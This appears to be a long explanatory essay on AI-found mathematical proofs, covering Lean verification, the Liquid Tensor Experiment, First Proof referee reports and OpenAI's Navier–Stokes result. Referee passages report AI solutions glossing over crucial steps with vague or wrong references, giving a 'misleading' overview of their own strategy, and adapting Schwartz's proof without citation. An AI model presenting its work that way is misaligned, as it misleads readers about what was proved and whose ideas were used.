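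The reply is weaker when the statement depends on advanced definitions. To state the geometric Langlands conjecture in Lean, someone would first have to define the two collections of objects it matches, and the ideas behind them fill long books. A specialist would have to read all those definitions to know what Lean had certified. Lean code that starts from Mochizuki's "3.11.5" has the same weakness.

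Definitions can be partly tested. After writing a formal definition of a group, we can prove in Lean that the 24 rotations of a cube satisfy it and that the whole numbers under subtraction do not. A bad definition will usually fail such tests. Klowden and Tao mention a less likely danger, that somebody could subtly alter a key definition in a shared library such as Mathlib, on which many proofs depend. Lean's developers can reduce that risk by reviewing changes, but this again relies on people reading carefully.

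Some trust is still necessary, as the objection holds, but people can have far less to read. The reduction is largest for statements about familiar objects, including many of the best-known open problems.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020 Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a theorem he and Dustin Clausen had proved while developing a new foundation for analysis, the part of mathematics that deals with limits and continuity. Much of their theory depended on it. Scholze had spent much of 2019 on the proof, but he thought nobody else had dared to look at the details, and he admitted to "some small lingering doubts". His position was in some ways like that of the mathematicians who proved the classification, but he made his doubts public while the theorem was still new.

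Johan Commelin led the team that took up the challenge, which became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. By early June 2021 the team had verified the part that worried Scholze most, and Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021) described this as a real contribution by a proof assistant to current research. The team finished verifying the whole theorem in July 2022, and the proof needed only minor corrections.

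Like Flyspeck, though on a smaller scale, the project confirmed a theorem. Scholze reported that it also taught him why his proof worked. The theorem involves a way of measuring size for which the "ball" around a point is shaped like a star with inward-curving sides. Such a shape is not convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points can leave it. The proof replaced the real numbers with a more complicated number system, and Scholze had not understood why this was necessary. To formalise one well-known lemma, the team had to prove a good deal of convex geometry. This made Scholze realise that changing the number system turned a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers.

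Commelin also found a simpler construction that replaced a deep result from another field, making the new proof more elementary than the original. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze called Lean an assistant "in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". Lean shows what remains to be proved at each point and what can be used to prove it, so a contributor can work on one lemma without keeping the rest of the argument in mind.

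Machine checking also changes who can take part in a proof. In the classification of finite simple groups, mathematicians relied on colleagues they knew and had often trained with. De Moura said in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians like Lean because they can collaborate "even with people that they never met before". A project leader can accept a lemma from a stranger if the statement is right and the kernel accepts the proof.

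The Liquid Tensor Experiment is the best evidence that formalising a proof can improve people's understanding of it, and it fits Gonthier's experience with planar maps. But it is only one project, in which an author was available to answer questions and the team wrote the formal proof themselves. Klowden and Tao estimate that formalising a written proof usually takes five to ten times as long as writing it did. Scholze's insight came from that slow work, from having to prove a lemma that a written proof would have cited. If an AI system had formalised the theorem overnight, it would have removed Scholze's doubts just as surely, but he might never have had a reason to look at the convex geometry.

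## How do AI systems find proofs, and why are the proofs often hard to follow?

The SAT solver behind the Pythagorean triples proof worked by trial and error, guessing colours. AI systems also work by trial and error, but they guess arguments, or steps in arguments. One part of the system produces the guesses and another has to identify the good ones.

### Guessing and checking

The guesses come from a language model trained on an enormous amount of text, including mathematical papers, to predict how a text continues. It writes a proof a word or so at a time, choosing among several likely continuations. The choice is partly random, so a second attempt at the same problem may take a different route.

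The checker may be a proof assistant, such as Lean, or another language model. Lean's result is almost certainly correct, but both the problem and the proof have to be written in Lean. A language model can check a proof written in ordinary prose, but it may miss an incorrect step.

Suppose a model finds a correct proof of some theorem in one attempt out of 100. If 500 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is more than 99 per cent. On average, five attempts will be correct, and a checker has to pick them out from the other 495. If the checker is a language model that wrongly passes one bad proof in 50, it will pass about ten wrong proofs along with the five correct ones. If the checker is Lean, it will pass only the five correct ones.

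In 1976 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, argued that a problem is well posed once there is a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) finds this idea in a series of systems from AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, to AlphaProof and its 2026 successor, AlphaProof Nexus. In each system, a neural network proposes candidates, an exact checker accepts or rejects them, and the network is trained on the checker's verdicts.

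AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, works inside Lean. Lean displays the goals still to be proved, AlphaProof's neural network suggests several tactics, and Lean runs each one and reports the goals that remain. The program searches the resulting tree, mostly along branches that the network rates as promising, until one branch has no goals left. It solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, after people had translated them into Lean.

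Many systems in 2026 write ordinary mathematical prose first and use Lean later, if at all. One is ProofCouncil, a harness built by a team mostly from ETH Zurich. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, defines a harness as software around a model that breaks a problem into steps, checks the work and calls the model many times. In June 2026 ProofCouncil relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, with some calls to models from Google and Anthropic. Running it cost 44 dollars on one problem that it solved flawlessly and 951 dollars on another that no system in the test solved.

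Other searches are much larger or much simpler. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI used a large swarm of agents (copies of a model that work on a problem at the same time) for its September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, and reportedly spent millions of dollars on computing. Nearly all the results the company released in October came from one agent answering one prompt. The prompt, quoted in thezvi's (2026) *New Math from OpenAI*, included the instruction that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution".

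### What the training rewards

Developers also use the checker's verdict to improve the model, a method called reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the model attempts a problem many times and the developers adjust its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, after each attempt:

change in weights ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log p

Here p is the probability that the model writes that attempt, and ∇ log p is the direction to move the weights to make the attempt more likely. R is 1 if the checker accepted the proof and 0 if it didn't, and b is the average score so far. If the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, b is 1/4, so an accepted proof counts for +3/4 and a rejected one for −1/4. The model becomes more likely to write proofs like the accepted ones and less likely to write proofs like the rejected ones.

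Nothing in the formula depends on how the proof reads. Consider this proof of the small theorem from the last section:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  have h1 : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
  have h2 : q ∧ q := And.intro h.right h.right
  exact And.intro h2.left h.left
```

The third line proves something irrelevant, and the fourth proves "q and q" only so that the last line can extract q from it. Lean accepts the proof, so training rewards it as much as the clean version. A reader spots the detours at once in a five-line proof, but in a 10,000-line proof she has to follow each one to find out whether it matters. According to Klowden and Tao, AlphaProof's olympiad solutions contained many redundant or inexplicable steps, although Lean had verified them.

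A developer could subtract a little from the reward for each line of a proof, which would soon get rid of unneeded lines such as 2 + 2 = 4. But a short proof isn't necessarily a clear one. The tactic grind proves this theorem in one word, which shows a reader only that the theorem is true.

This argument about incentives has limits. A language model starts with the habits of the people whose papers it learned from, and rewarding correctness need not erase them. Developers can also use other rewards, and companies rarely publish exactly what they reward. But there is some evidence that companies treat presentation as a separate job. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes the company's February 2026 attempts at an earlier set of research problems. OpenAI passed drafts back and forth between its research model and ChatGPT "for verification, formatting, and style", and for some problems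 people picked the best of several attempts.

Chuma and colleagues also point out that a large search has to abandon most of the paths open to it, and that it chooses which ones using a valuation stored in the network's weights. The checker inspects only the finished proof, so the record contains no reason for choosing one path over another. Hamami and Morris hold that we understand a proof when we can reconstruct its plan, but a proof found this way may never have had one, so the reader has to supply it. Chuma and colleagues are partly making a case for a computer memory they designed, but their point about search doesn't depend on it.

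### Proofs without a smell

Klowden and Tao call the proofs that result from such training "odorless." They say experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by its smell before checking any of its steps. An argument smells right if a reader can tell which parts are crucial, which are new, and which are routine. Such a proof is also more robust. One wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, but a reader can probably repair it if the strategy is clear and resembles others that have worked.

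Only part of a mathematical argument is deduction that a program can check. The rest explains why anyone would try this approach, why it works, and whether it extends to other problems. Klowden and Tao call this the penumbra, and human authors tend to supply it as they write. A system trained only for formal correctness could produce proofs that look well written and pass every check but teach the reader surprisingly little. Training for the penumbra would also be hard, because no program can score it reliably and because published papers leave out most of the attempts that led to the successful argument.

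Klowden and Tao present this as a possibility, and cite only AlphaProof's proofs for it. Proofs can also be hard to follow for different reasons. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI proofs of ancient Greek propositions with those in Thomas Heath's English edition of Euclid, and separates proofs that take a different route from those that take the same route in more or less detail. An unfamiliar route may be worth learning, but the wrong amount of detail on a familiar route is just bad writing. The comparison can also be unfair to the AI. An AI judge marked two proofs as incomplete because Heath also dealt with cubes, although the propositions mentioned only squares.

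### What referees thought of the writing

The best evidence on AI proofs of new results comes from First Proof. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not yet published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. Several leading models had already failed on all ten in half-hour trials. In late May and early June 2026 the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, giving each 24 hours and no human help. Thirty specialists then refereed the anonymous solutions, with two or three referees for each.

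A solution passed if the editors rated it "essentially flawless" or in need of only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

| System | Built by | Problems passed | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus | 6 (no answer to one problem, for technical reasons) | 3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | 5 | 4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 5 | 117 |
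| Momus | Princeton | 1 | about 1,000 |

A pass is only weak evidence that a solution was well written, because the organisers told referees not to rank a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions" however bad its exposition was. The evidence on readability is therefore in the referees' comments.

The most common complaint was that the systems explained routine steps in meticulous detail and hurried past the hard ones, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a reference to a paper that did not contain the result. One solution explained that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. Another used "admissible" throughout without defining it. None of the solutions to a geometry problem included a diagram, which people in that field need in order to see whether a construction works. Another solution was correct in every detail, but a referee called its overview of its own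 strategy "at best misleading". This last fault fits the odorless description well, because a checker would have verified the steps but not the overview.

Two AI systems solved a problem about a kind of lattice with proofs that the editors rated essentially flawless. The problem's authors had worked on it for four or five months in all. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof followed the same general strategy as theirs, but one referee found it had "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Another referee said the technical arguments in UCLA's proof were so interleaved and unmotivated that they were hard to check line by line.

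Benny Sudakov and Aleksa Milojević contributed a problem that shows what a correct solution can miss. We divide a stake of 1 among several independent bets, each of which wins with probability p. On average, a fraction p of the stake is on winning bets. The problem is to find the values of p for which the chance of doing at least that well is at least p, however we divide the stake. With three equal bets and p = 0.4, we need at least two wins, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. This is less than 0.4, so 0.4 is not one of these values.

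ProofCouncil found that the property fails for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved that it holds for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. It also proved it for 2/k, where k is any whole number from 6 upwards, a family of values that nobody seems to have covered before. Its central tool was a version of a well-known conjecture from the 1980s, by Manickam, Miklós and Singhi, about how many groups of k numbers must have a non-negative sum if all the numbers together do. ProofCouncil did not identify this connection, which would have let it use a partial result on the conjecture to settle every p below 10⁻⁴⁶. Sudakov and Milojević considered the connection the main novelty of their own solution. All three referees rightly passed ProofCouncil's answer, but a reader would not learn from it that the puzzle about bets belongs to a subject people have studied for almost forty years.

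Missing citations have a similar effect, because readers don't know where to find the original explanation. Richard Schwartz set a problem closely related to his theorem on how short a paper strip can be and still form a Möbius band. The three systems that solved it all adapted his published proof, and two did not cite it. One kept his labels for the parts of the figure. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a human author would have been accused of plagiarism.

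Some comments in the same report count against the idea that AI proofs are odourless. Referees thought ChatGPT's solution to a problem in computability theory was perhaps slightly better written than a typical human one. They called one of ProofCouncil's proofs "the closest facsimile to one that might be written by an actual mathematician". On a problem about a randomly fluctuating equation, ProofCouncil took a different route from the authors' and proved something stronger along the way. All three referees were impressed, although they wanted it to announce its key lemma earlier, a request good referees often make of human authors too.

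Clear prose also did not guarantee a correct argument. ChatGPT's solution to a problem in matroid theory was generally clear, but it had only a vague paragraph with irrelevant references in place of the crucial step. Bad mathematics used to have visible warning signs more often, so readers who rely on these signs may judge AI proofs less accurately than human ones.

The third batch, in October, scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and used newer models. Counting a mean correctness score of at least 0.5 (on a scale from −1 to 1) as a pass, ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra, the model it now mainly relied on, solved seven. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that referees gave four of ProofCouncil's solutions full marks for exposition. But First Proof reported that about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for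 exposition, and described the writing as generally weak. Such uneven writing from the same system on the same day looks more like the result of leaving clarity, but not correctness, largely to chance than like a fixed limit on what a machine can write.

First Proof's problems were also more likely to have readable answers, because each had a human proof, of at most 8 pages in the second batch and 12 in the third. This made the referees' task easier than reading a machine's proof of something no person had proved.

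### Counterexamples

A counterexample is usually easier to check than a proof that something always holds. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed in the plane.

In a square grid of n points with unit spacing, each inner point has four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2n pairs. We can get more pairs by shrinking the grid until a longer distance becomes the unit. Since 65 = 8² + 1² = 7² + 4², every inner point of a large grid has 16 others at distance √65, eight reached by moving 8 one way and 1 the other, and eight by moving 7 and 4. Making √65 the unit gives about 8n pairs. Using 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 instead gives 32 neighbours and about 16n pairs. These numbers can be written as sums of two squares in many ways because of the identity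 that Diophantus's observation led to, which shows that the product of two such sums is another. Larger grids let us use larger products, but the number of pairs per point grows very slowly, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

A disproof has to describe better arrangements for larger and larger n, and a reader can then count the pairs, whereas a reader of a general proof has to be sure that it misses no case. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, is a useful judge of such results because he has also exposed false ones. When an OpenAI executive claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, Bloom called it "a dramatic misrepresentation", since the model had only found solutions in papers that Bloom did not know. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he described ten results that OpenAI announced in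 August 2026 as "big news" and ranked them above the unit distance counterexample.

A counterexample can be easy to verify but hard to understand. The Jacobian conjecture says, roughly, that if a polynomial map scales volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes it. In July 2026 people using Anthropic's model Fable announced a counterexample in three dimensions. A reader can check it with a brief calculation, confirming that the factor is constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place. Tao said it looked like a "massive miracle" when presented this way, and he wrote out an explanation as an exercise for himself. Chuma and colleagues recount this and also quote the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, who said that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem".

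### The October release

The manuscripts that DeMillo and Lipton called pollution came out on 6 October 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI grouped the 722 manuscripts into 372 families in its repository. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The figure of more than 300 results in some reports refers to families. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, leaving 719, and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

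*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases for another 27 per cent. That is about 234 full solutions, or about 6 per cent of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model. The average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

About 42 per cent of the main results came with a complete formal proof. OpenAI counted 162 manuscripts verified in Lean, which is only 22 per cent of the total but describes roughly the same number of proofs. For the rest, readers depend on the written versions, and OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors. Leech and colleagues wrote that, by 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Most of the collection therefore still needed somebody to read at least a page of it carefully.

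The best-known manuscript is a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. It claims that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. Earlier results had ruled out zeros only in a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so checking that it matches the paper's claim is quick. Someone outside OpenAI has already rerun the Lean check. People at OpenAI edited the paper to make it more readable, which suggests that the company was not satisfied with the model's version.

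Other manuscripts depend on each other. One claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof takes 62 pages and relies on two further results from the same release, which were also unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. A referee has to read all three or trust the other two. The papers that classified the finite simple groups also depended on each other, but the mathematicians who wrote them could ask each other questions.

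OpenAI has promised better citations, exposition and presentation in future releases, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, and has offered to pay for workshops on the results. It had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which said that publication was only the start and that people would need time to understand the work. The consultation was not an endorsement, and Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the group asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers cannot use. The group had also asked them to publish how they obtained their results. OpenAI gave the prompts and a shortened account of the model's attempts for ten of the 372 families, so readers of the other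 362 have the finished argument but no record of what the model tried first.

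## What did mathematicians learn from the AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations?

On 8 September 2026, a month before it released the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to model the flow of air, water and blood. Mathematicians soon agreed that the proof was probably correct, but several said they had learned very little from it. Specialists have since begun to explain it, and a different proof of a stronger result has appeared.

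### The problem and the claim

The equations apply Newton's second law to every small parcel of a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the velocity at each point, and the left side is the acceleration of a parcel of fluid as the flow carries it along. The right side is the sum of the push from differences in pressure p, the friction between neighbouring parcels, which depends on the viscosity ν, and any outside force f, such as gravity or a propeller. A second equation requires each parcel to keep the same volume.

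Friction evens out differences in speed, but the term (u · ∇)u can concentrate them. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that generalised solutions exist for all time, but he could not show that they stay smooth, meaning that the velocity has derivatives of every order. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid moves infinitely fast, so the equations would stop describing real fluids at a singularity.

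The institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B are that a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space (A) or in space that repeats periodically (B). Statements C and D are that a flow can break down in these two settings, and to prove them one may choose both the starting flow and a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* claims C. For any viscosity, it constructs a smooth force, zero outside a bounded region, that acts on a fluid initially at rest and makes its top speed grow without limit as time approaches 1. The total kinetic energy stays bounded. D follows because the whole flow fits inside a box, and copies of the box fill space.

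Proving statement C does not disprove statement A. According to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*, a fluid that breaks down when pushed in exactly the right way might still behave perfectly if left alone, which is the case most mathematicians study. But Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, evidently thinks the result counts as a solution. He said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

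The Clay Mathematics Institute has been more careful. Gamburd reports that within a week the institute said it was contemplating the announcement that the problem had "apparently been settled". Its rules have long required publication and then at least two years of scrutiny before it considers an award. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

### How OpenAI produced the proof

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the effort began on 1 September, after the company heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Its staff asked some groups of agents to prove A or B and others to prove C or D. They also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours and found a singularity that needs no outside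 force.

OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. They finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise the proof in Lean.

By OpenAI's count, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) while solving the problem. The paper has 166 pages, so they wrote nearly 800 million tokens for each page. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts it at $6 million to $10 million, based on the company's public prices. Outsiders cannot check how the search went,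 but they can examine the paper and the Lean code, which Gamburd puts at 616,000 lines. When he wrote, soon after the announcement, nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole paper.

### How the flow breaks down

The equations are easy to solve if we may choose the force f. We can put in any flow in which parcels keep their volume and set f equal to whatever is left over. But if the flow has a singularity, the force will usually become infinite too. OpenAI's agents had to find a flow for which the terms in the equation grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

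The flow is a vortex, which OpenAI describes in a few pages near the start of the paper. Fluid spirals inward and escapes up and down along the axis. A parcel that feels no friction keeps the same angular momentum, so its speed around the axis doubles when its distance from the axis halves. Friction carries some angular momentum back out, and the inflow has to make up the loss.

At time τ before the singularity, the core of the vortex has a radius of about τ^(1/2), a height of about τ^(1/2−h) and a speed of about τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed positive number below 1/100. If we ignore h, then when τ shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the core becomes 100 times narrower, shorter and faster. Its volume falls by a factor of a million. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so it falls by a factor of 100. The speed can therefore become infinite while the energy stays finite.

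The small number h lets rotation slowly strengthen relative to friction. The fluid makes more and more turns in the time friction takes to act across the core, and the difference in speed between neighbouring layers grows.

Far from the axis, the fluid only circles, more slowly at greater distances, and needs no outside force. In a ring between this region and the core, the two flows do not match. An outside force holding them together would become infinite.

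OpenAI's solution adds ripples to the ring. Suppose fluid moving outward at speed 1 also circles faster than average by 1, while fluid moving inward at speed 1 circles slower than average by 1. The ripple doesn't change the average outward or circling velocity. But both halves carry angular momentum outward, since 1 × 1 and (−1) × (−1) are both 1. The ripples therefore push on the larger flow from within, and two kinds of ripple together can supply the circling and vertical momentum that the ring lacks.

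An exponentially small outside force starts each ripple, and steep differences in speed make it grow. The same differences wind it into shorter and shorter waves until friction destroys it. Finer ripples replace it as the singularity approaches, and a long series of corrections removes the remaining errors.

### The debt to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

The Madrid mathematician Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years building singular flows with an outside force, without using AI. Quanta reports that OpenAI and its rivals, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, relied heavily on this work. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. OpenAI's paper names neither of them in its account of earlier research.

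Their method adds infinitely many layers to a flow, as Terence Tao explains in a 2026 post, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*. Each new layer is a small ripple with a much higher frequency than the last. The existing flow amplifies this ripple until it dominates the flow just before the singularity. Each layer also adds a little to the outside force.

The total force may not be smooth, because differentiating a ripple of frequency k multiplies its size by k. Suppose each layer adds a ripple of height 1/k² to the force, with frequencies 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The first derivatives have sizes 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on, which add up to a finite total. The third derivatives have sizes 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, which do not. For the force to be smooth, the heights must shrink faster than any power of 1/k. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had produced singularities in a version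 of the Euler equations with a rough force. Alpöge and Buckmaster did so with a smooth force in August 2026.

In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett (2026) reports that OpenAI's proof follows a method similar to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's. Both methods use a force and finer and finer ripples that the larger flow amplifies. But Tao (2026) says that the ripples barely affect the larger flow in the Córdoba–Martínez-Zoroa method, whereas OpenAI's have to affect it because they carry the missing momentum. That part of the proof looks closer to an older technique called convex integration, and OpenAI cites work of that kind.

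### What the first readers learned

James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. He was one of 25 medallists who signed a statement that month criticising AI companies' goals in mathematics. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper does not show which parts are important, which are routine, or how an idea in one place is used in another. Buckmaster called it "a terribly written paper", though by then he was in a public dispute with OpenAI.

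Mathematicians still thought the theorem was true, mostly because the Lean code compiled. Gómez-Serrano said the community seemed to have reached a consensus on this. Checking that the Lean statement expresses the intended theorem is also easier here than for a theorem like geometric Langlands, because the claim involves only velocities, forces, derivatives and integrals.

NPR's headline goes too far, because a specialist could learn the physical picture of the vortex from the opening pages. Gómez-Serrano's complaint is about the other 160 or so pages, and it is very close to what Klowden and Tao mean by an odorless proof. To adapt the argument to another equation, a reader would have to work out which estimates were essential.

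Tao's experience with the work of Alpöge and Buckmaster was very different. Buckmaster explained its main ideas to him in a half-hour phone call, which Tao described as a refreshing change from AI-based communication. Gamburd treats that call as a dividing line, arguing that a proof is legible, however it was found, if one person can explain its gist to another in half an hour.

The contrast is less sharp than he suggests. AI models also wrote the first version of the Alpöge–Buckmaster proof, which Buckmaster called the most horrendous he had ever read. After Lean verified it, the pair spent about two weeks trying to make it readable, and Buckmaster still described one of the three papers they released on 7 September as "AI slop". Tao learned the main ideas but not the details, and said he had more digesting to do. Somebody who knows fluid mechanics could probably also explain the gist of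 OpenAI's vortex in half an hour. But in September nobody could answer questions about OpenAI's proof the way Buckmaster could about his own, because no person had found the argument or rewritten it.

Tao thinks that solving such problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding mathematics better. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, he used Navier–Stokes as an example of how AI could harm a field. According to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), he imagined a company that runs the whole search in private, so that the problem is technically solved but mathematics gains almost nothing.

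### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge, who collaborated in a personal capacity, used OpenAI's Codex for much of their work. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster as writing that OpenAI turned to the problem only after hearing about their progress, and that he asked whether it had trained its model on their sessions and did not get an answer. He also said that the company had pressed him to publish without Alpöge because Alpöge works for a competitor. OpenAI agrees that rumours prompted its effort, and says it later realised they were about the pair. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, that it offered them a joint announcement, and that it recognises their priority on the Euler equations with a force. It concedes that de-identified data from their use of its products might have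 helped to improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Bubeck called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory", and Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* reports that he denied asking for Alpöge's name to be removed. Only OpenAI can check what its model was trained on, although anyone can compare the published proofs.

### What specialists have worked out since

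Mathematicians began writing about OpenAI's proof within weeks. Some of the first papers use the theorem without relying on its proof. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, start with any smooth flow, make the fluid still in a small pocket, and place a shrunken copy of OpenAI's vortex inside. The two flows do not overlap, so they do not disturb each other.

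A smaller copy also needs less force overall. If we shrink the vortex by a factor of λ, the equations make the force λ³ times stronger, but it acts on a region 1/λ as wide and for 1/λ² as long. Suppose we measure a force by squaring it, adding up the squares over space, taking the square root and then adding up over time. The total changes by

λ³ × λ^(−3/2) × λ^(−2) = λ^(−1/2)

A copy 100 times smaller therefore needs a tenth of the force. A measure that also counts s derivatives adds a factor of λ^s, so the total shrinks only if s is less than 1/2. Cao and colleagues find the same threshold. Below it, an arbitrarily small change to the force can make a fluid that starts at rest break down. This result adds to what mathematicians know about the equations, but someone could prove it after reading only about the first page of OpenAI's paper.

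*Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) examines what OpenAI's flow depends on. It lists the flow's general features, such as a singularity at a single isolated point, and studies any solution that shares them when the force is analytic. A power series describes an analytic function near every point, so the function's values in one small region determine it everywhere. OpenAI's force cannot be analytic, because it is zero outside a bounded region but not inside it.

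As the title indicates, solutions of this kind stay smooth if the force is analytic. A force of zero is analytic, so a vortex like OpenAI's could not form in a fluid with no force acting on it. If this result holds up, it is probably the most informative thing anyone has learned from the proof so far, because it means that removing the force requires a different kind of flow.

The most direct attempt to rework the proof comes in two parts. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) appeared in September and builds the vortex, with a mismatch in the ring that ripples can cancel. *Part II* (2026) followed in November and adds the ripples. Splitting the argument this way partly answers Gómez-Serrano's complaint, since a reader can see what each half has to achieve for the other. By November the proof was moving from the fourth degree of understanding towards the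 third, where people can explain the strategy and leave the individual inferences to the machine.

OpenAI's 57-page manuscript on the Euler equations without a force may have taught mathematicians more about method than the Navier–Stokes proof has. Somebody has written an exposition of it, and *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) proposes to apply the manuscript's construction to the equation for water seeping through sand. Avigad counts the ability to use a technique on a new problem as part of understanding, and nobody seems to have used the Navier–Stokes proof's techniques this way yet.

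### Without the force

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released two more results they had obtained with heavy use of AI. They worked on one of them with the mathematician Matei Coiculescu.

| Announced | By | Equations | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Euler | smooth |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Euler | none |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes | smooth |
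| 20 November | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | Euler | none |
| 20 November | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Navier–Stokes | none |

The last result is the strongest. If it is correct, a fluid that starts smooth can break down without any external force, so statement A is false, which answers the question most specialists cared about.

According to *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), the 79-page proof takes one of the routes that experts expected. A computer first finds an approximate flow that looks the same each time we zoom in by a certain factor. The mathematicians then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. Similarly, 1.414² is slightly less than 2 and 1.415² is slightly more, so the exact square root of 2 must lie between 1.414 and 1.415, although we have calculated only approximations. For a fluid,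 the proof needs strict limits on how far the approximate flow is from satisfying the equations and on how much the equations can magnify that error. Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou had already used this kind of argument for the Euler equations in a cylinder with a solid wall.

The paper comes with a Lean formalisation, but the proof also depends on a numerical certificate, presumably the data that describe the approximate flow and bound its errors. In late November, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the pair had not yet released the certificate, and nobody outside the team had reported carrying out the statement check. Until they release it, outsiders cannot verify the whole proof. OpenAI's result therefore has stronger independent support, although it is easier to explain why the newer proof should work.

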